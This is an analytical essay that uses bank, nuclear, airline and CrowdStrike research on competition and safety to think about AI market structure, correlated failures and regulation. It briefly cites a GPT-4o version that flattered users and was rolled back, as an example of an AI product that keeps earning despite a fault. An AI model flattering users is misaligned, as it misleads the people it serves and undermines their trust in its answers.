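Suppose a bank can earn 5 from safe loans or take a gamble with a 90% chance of earning 12 and a 10% chance of ruining the bank. Insurance repays the depositors, so they don't demand higher interest from a risky bank. If the charter is worth *V*, safe loans give the owners 5 + *V* and the gamble gives them 0.9 × (12 + *V*) on average. The gamble pays better whenever *V* is below 58. A bank with a charter worth 100 therefore makes safe loans, but it will gamble if competition cuts the charter's value to 40. Keeley found that American banks with less valuable charters held less capital and took more risk.

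*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) showed that concentration can make banks riskier by leading their borrowers to take more risk. For example, a business might borrow 100 and choose between a safe project that returns 120 and a risky one that returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If competing banks charge 5% interest, the business owes 105, so the safe project leaves it 15 and the risky one 12.5 on average. If a bank without competitors charges 15%, the safe project leaves only 5 and the risky one 7.5, so the business chooses the risky project and the bank gets more bad loans.

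Both mechanisms could apply to AI. A dominant learner's market position would be extremely valuable, like a bank's charter, which should make its owner cautious as long as it would lose that position after a disaster. But high prices might push its customers into taking risks. For example, a hospital that pays heavily for its AI could save money by dismissing the staff who check the AI's work.

The evidence from banks does not settle which mechanism is stronger. Boyd and de Nicoló described the earlier studies as "mixed". In *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007) then examined about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries, and found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found almost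 no relationship on average. The results depended on how researchers defined competition and stability.

An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. Competition seems to increase risk-taking more in countries where deposit insurance is generous and banks resemble each other. *Balancing Prudential Regulation and Competition Considerations in Banking* (Marques, 2025) concludes that competition can make banking more stable when regulators enforce sound rules on capital and risk. The paper may lean toward competition because it comes from the competition division of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Its point about large banks still weakens Keeley's argument, because a bank that expects the government to rescue it can gamble without risking its charter. The owner of a dominant learner might expect the same protection if most of the economy could not work without its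 system.

According to *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), regulators encouraged mergers when banks were unstable because they believed competition was dangerous. In 2023, Switzerland ended a crisis at Credit Suisse by arranging for its larger rival UBS to buy it, leaving one very large bank in place of two. A government that rescued a failing AI company this way would help create a dominant learner.

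### Banks that spread their risks the same way

Even if competition has little effect on how often a typical bank fails, it matters whether banks fail together. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, showed that when banks spread their money across the same investments, each can lower its own risk of failure while raising the risk that many fail at once.

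Two hypothetical banks can each put money into two investments. In any year, each investment has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 50%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 12% of its money. If each bank puts everything into a different investment, any loss ruins it, so each has a 10% chance of failing. If both banks split their money equally between the two investments, they survive a 20% loss on one of them, because they lose only 10% overall. But they now hold the same investments, so they always fail together, and there is a 4.6% chance that they do, because both investments lose money or either one loses half its value.

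| Arrangement | A given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one investment | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Both banks split between the same two | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Each bank splits between a different two | 4.6% | 9% | 0.2% |

Splitting the money halves each bank's risk, so managers have good reason to do it, and a regulator examining one bank at a time would approve. For the economy, the shared split is worse than no split if losing both banks does more than five times the damage of losing one. That is plausible, since customers of a single failed bank can go to the other. The third arrangement, which needs four investments instead of two, is better than the shared split if losing both banks does more than twice the damage of losing one. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators reward banks for this kind of variety.

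Without the rare 50% loss, sharing would do no harm in this example, because both banks would still fail only when both investments lost money. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found a similar tipping point in models of bank networks, where diversification became harmful once about 2% of shocks came from a distribution with occasional extreme losses.

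Customers of AI companies could have the same problem. Two hospitals might each divide their work between the same two AI suppliers. An ordinary outage at one supplier would slow both hospitals without closing either, but a severe fault, such as one that corrupted patient records, could close both. Similarly, the developers of 40 specialists may each be right to start from the best-tested base model, but if they all do, the specialists share a common cause of failure like the one in the beta-factor model. No firm in either example has been careless, so inspecting firms one at a time would not reveal the problem.

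### American reactors sold to competing firms

The closest study of safety under competition comes from nuclear power. For about 40 years, utilities ran American reactors, and regulators set their prices to cover their costs. Most utilities owned only one or two reactors. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated electricity, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

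Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at reactors that were not. If fires fell by two a year at the sold reactors and by one at the others, for example, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of one a year, because better equipment or stricter rules could explain the rest. Hausman examined unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. All four tended to improve after the sales, although such events are rare and the estimates were imprecise. The sold reactors also produced considerably more electricity.

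The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that it did not deteriorate. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied the same year. An earlier version of the original study, Hausman (2011), had claimed only that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased", and the replication is consistent with the claim that it did not deteriorate. Because these events are so rare, however, both analyses could have missed a modest deterioration.

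Hausman suggests that safety held up because a stopped reactor earns nothing. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day offline costs a competitive owner a lot of profit. A utility whose customers covered its costs had less to lose. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules. The law also limits what owners pay after a catastrophic accident, so they have too little financial incentive to avoid one. Hausman could not measure that risk directly.

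An AI product often keeps running and earning money despite a fault, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did, so an AI company has less reason to prevent faults than a reactor's owner does. A regulator that could suspend AI systems would narrow that difference, but only for faults its inspectors could find.

*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) describes how ownership also became more concentrated with the sales. Companies with many reactors could spread good practices among them, so some of the benefit might have come from having fewer owners rather than from competition. The new owners were also competing to run existing reactors well, not racing to finish a new design first, so the results are better evidence of how developers might look after a released system than of how much they might rush before release.

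Benson (2022) found in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* that American reactors that had gone through longer licensing reviews later had fewer safety events that their operators had to report. The reviews may have caught faults, but those reactors might also have differed in other ways, such as having newer designs.

### Airline profits and accidents

Until 1978, a federal board controlled American airlines' fares and routes. When Congress removed those controls, critics worried that price competition would lead airlines to cut maintenance and training. According to an article from the Cato Institute, which favors deregulation, fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year before the change and 3.8 after it, even though people were flying more. But aircraft and air traffic control were improving throughout, so accidents would probably have fallen anyway.

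Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, separated some of these causes using records of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose controlled for changes that affected every airline in a given year, and for each airline's flight lengths, experience and share of international flights. Because an accident lowers profits in the year it happens, Rose used the previous year's profits. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was followed by about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect some airlines having better managers. Rose found no increase in accident risk after 1978.

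The link was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. Large airlines may borrow more easily in a bad year or get more attention from inspectors. According to BYU News, a later study by Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets. Managers who are about to miss a target may be the most tempted to spend less on safety.

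If AI companies behave the same way, the number of competitors could matter less than how many are short of money or close to a profit target. Forty specialists would probably include several struggling firms, which might cut safety effort even if their niches sheltered them from direct rivals. Regulators could inspect those firms more often, much as Rose suggested for airlines. A dominant learner's owner could usually afford safety, but it might still cut corners to meet a profit forecast.

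Aircraft manufacturers resemble AI developers more than airlines do, since one design serves many customers. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a new Airbus model, and a single faulty sensor could cause its flight control software to push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee investigation in 2020 blamed several failures, including the pressure to compete with Airbus and a regulator that had delegated too much of its work to Boeing. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, in the United States for 20 months. Airlines could fly other models in the meantime, though few had enough spare aircraft to replace all the grounded ones.

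### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty update can cause widespread damage even if its supplier is far from a monopoly. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of attack, and often sends out new instructions for recognizing threats. On July 19, 2024, it sent out instructions that referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software receiving them supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it crashed Windows. An automatic checker should have caught the mismatch, but it was also faulty.

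CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows. The damage was large despite this small share because many of the computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over several days.

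Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers. Many could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. OpenAI could undo the update that made its model flatter users much faster, because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, which still worked. The owner of a continual learner might be able to restore the old weights centrally but not to undo what the system had already done to customers' records or machines.

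Competition limited the spread of the CrowdStrike failure, because computers with another company's security software kept working. If every Windows computer had used CrowdStrike, the same mistake could have stopped most of them. But competition did not protect CrowdStrike's own customers, since few organizations install two such products on one computer.

CrowdStrike then began releasing these updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to accept them. Both measures delay protection against new attacks, which is one reason a security company might be reluctant to adopt them. The owner of a pooled learner would face the same tradeoff, because testing an update on a few customers first would delay the benefits of what the system had learned for everyone else.

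### Counting failures before they become disasters

Researchers could study these industries because they could count failures. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.35 accidents a year, and investigators agreed on what an accident was. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, partly because a wrong answer that harms someone months later may never appear in any record. Airlines and reactors also changed little from year to year. If a learning AI system's failures rise after a competitor appears, the cause might be the competition or something the system has just learned.

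Near misses could provide more data than accidents, and sooner. In the early 1980s, the airlines in Rose's study reported 87 incidents per million departures, compared with about three accidents. But careful airlines may report more of their incidents than careless ones, which may be why higher profits were associated with more reported incidents at the largest airlines. If an AI regulator punished companies for every report, they would learn to report less, so the regulator would need to reward honest reporting or check the companies' logs itself.

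### Stress tests and rules for systemically important firms

Bank regulators have developed tools for failures that affect many firms at once. One is the stress test, in which every large bank calculates its losses under the same imagined crisis. In 2009, the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banking groups and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

An AI stress test could give every major system the same simulated emergency, such as a cyberattack or misleading news about a bank, and count how many made the same dangerous mistake. This would estimate the chance of shared failure more directly than comparing scores on ordinary questions. It would work for specialists whose fields overlapped enough for them to face the same emergency. Regulators should keep the scenarios secret, because training on the same emergencies might make the systems more alike.

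Banks whose failure would damage the whole financial system must hold extra capital and write plans for closing down without a public rescue. Regulators identify these banks by their size, their links to other institutions and how easily others could replace their services, among other things.

Bank capital has no exact equivalent in AI. Money set aside could compensate people for damage, but it would not stop a system that was behaving dangerously. Spare capacity would help more. A regulator could require a developer to keep an older version ready to run, or require hospitals to keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a week, and could tighten these requirements as more of the economy depends on one system. A closure plan would also help if the developer rehearsed it. Spare capacity and a closure plan would both be expensive for a dominant learner, because no other supplier could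 take over most of its work and its older versions would lack recent experience.

Rules based on a firm's importance can miss a group of smaller firms that fail together. *Systemic risk prevention policies targeting systemically important banks* argues that supervisors have focused on the soundness of individual banks and given less attention to the connections between them. Forty specialists could all depend on one base model while each is too small to qualify for extra rules. Regulators would need to count everyone who uses a base model, including those who use it through other companies' products, and apply the extra rules to the base model's developer. They could also follow Beale and colleagues' suggestion and set looser requirements for a specialist that could show its errors differed from its competitors'.

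*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper funded by Microsoft, explains that a developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and that customers may never hear about those weaknesses. Existing rules usually hold the regulated user, such as a bank, responsible for both the model's weaknesses and its use. The paper argues that developers and the companies that adapt models should share that responsibility, and that reviewing failures afterwards works poorly for systems that act on their own. A regulator could check a dominant learner's supply chain at one company, but for 40 specialists it would have to trace which models, data and cloud services they shared, and update that record whenever one of them changed supplier.
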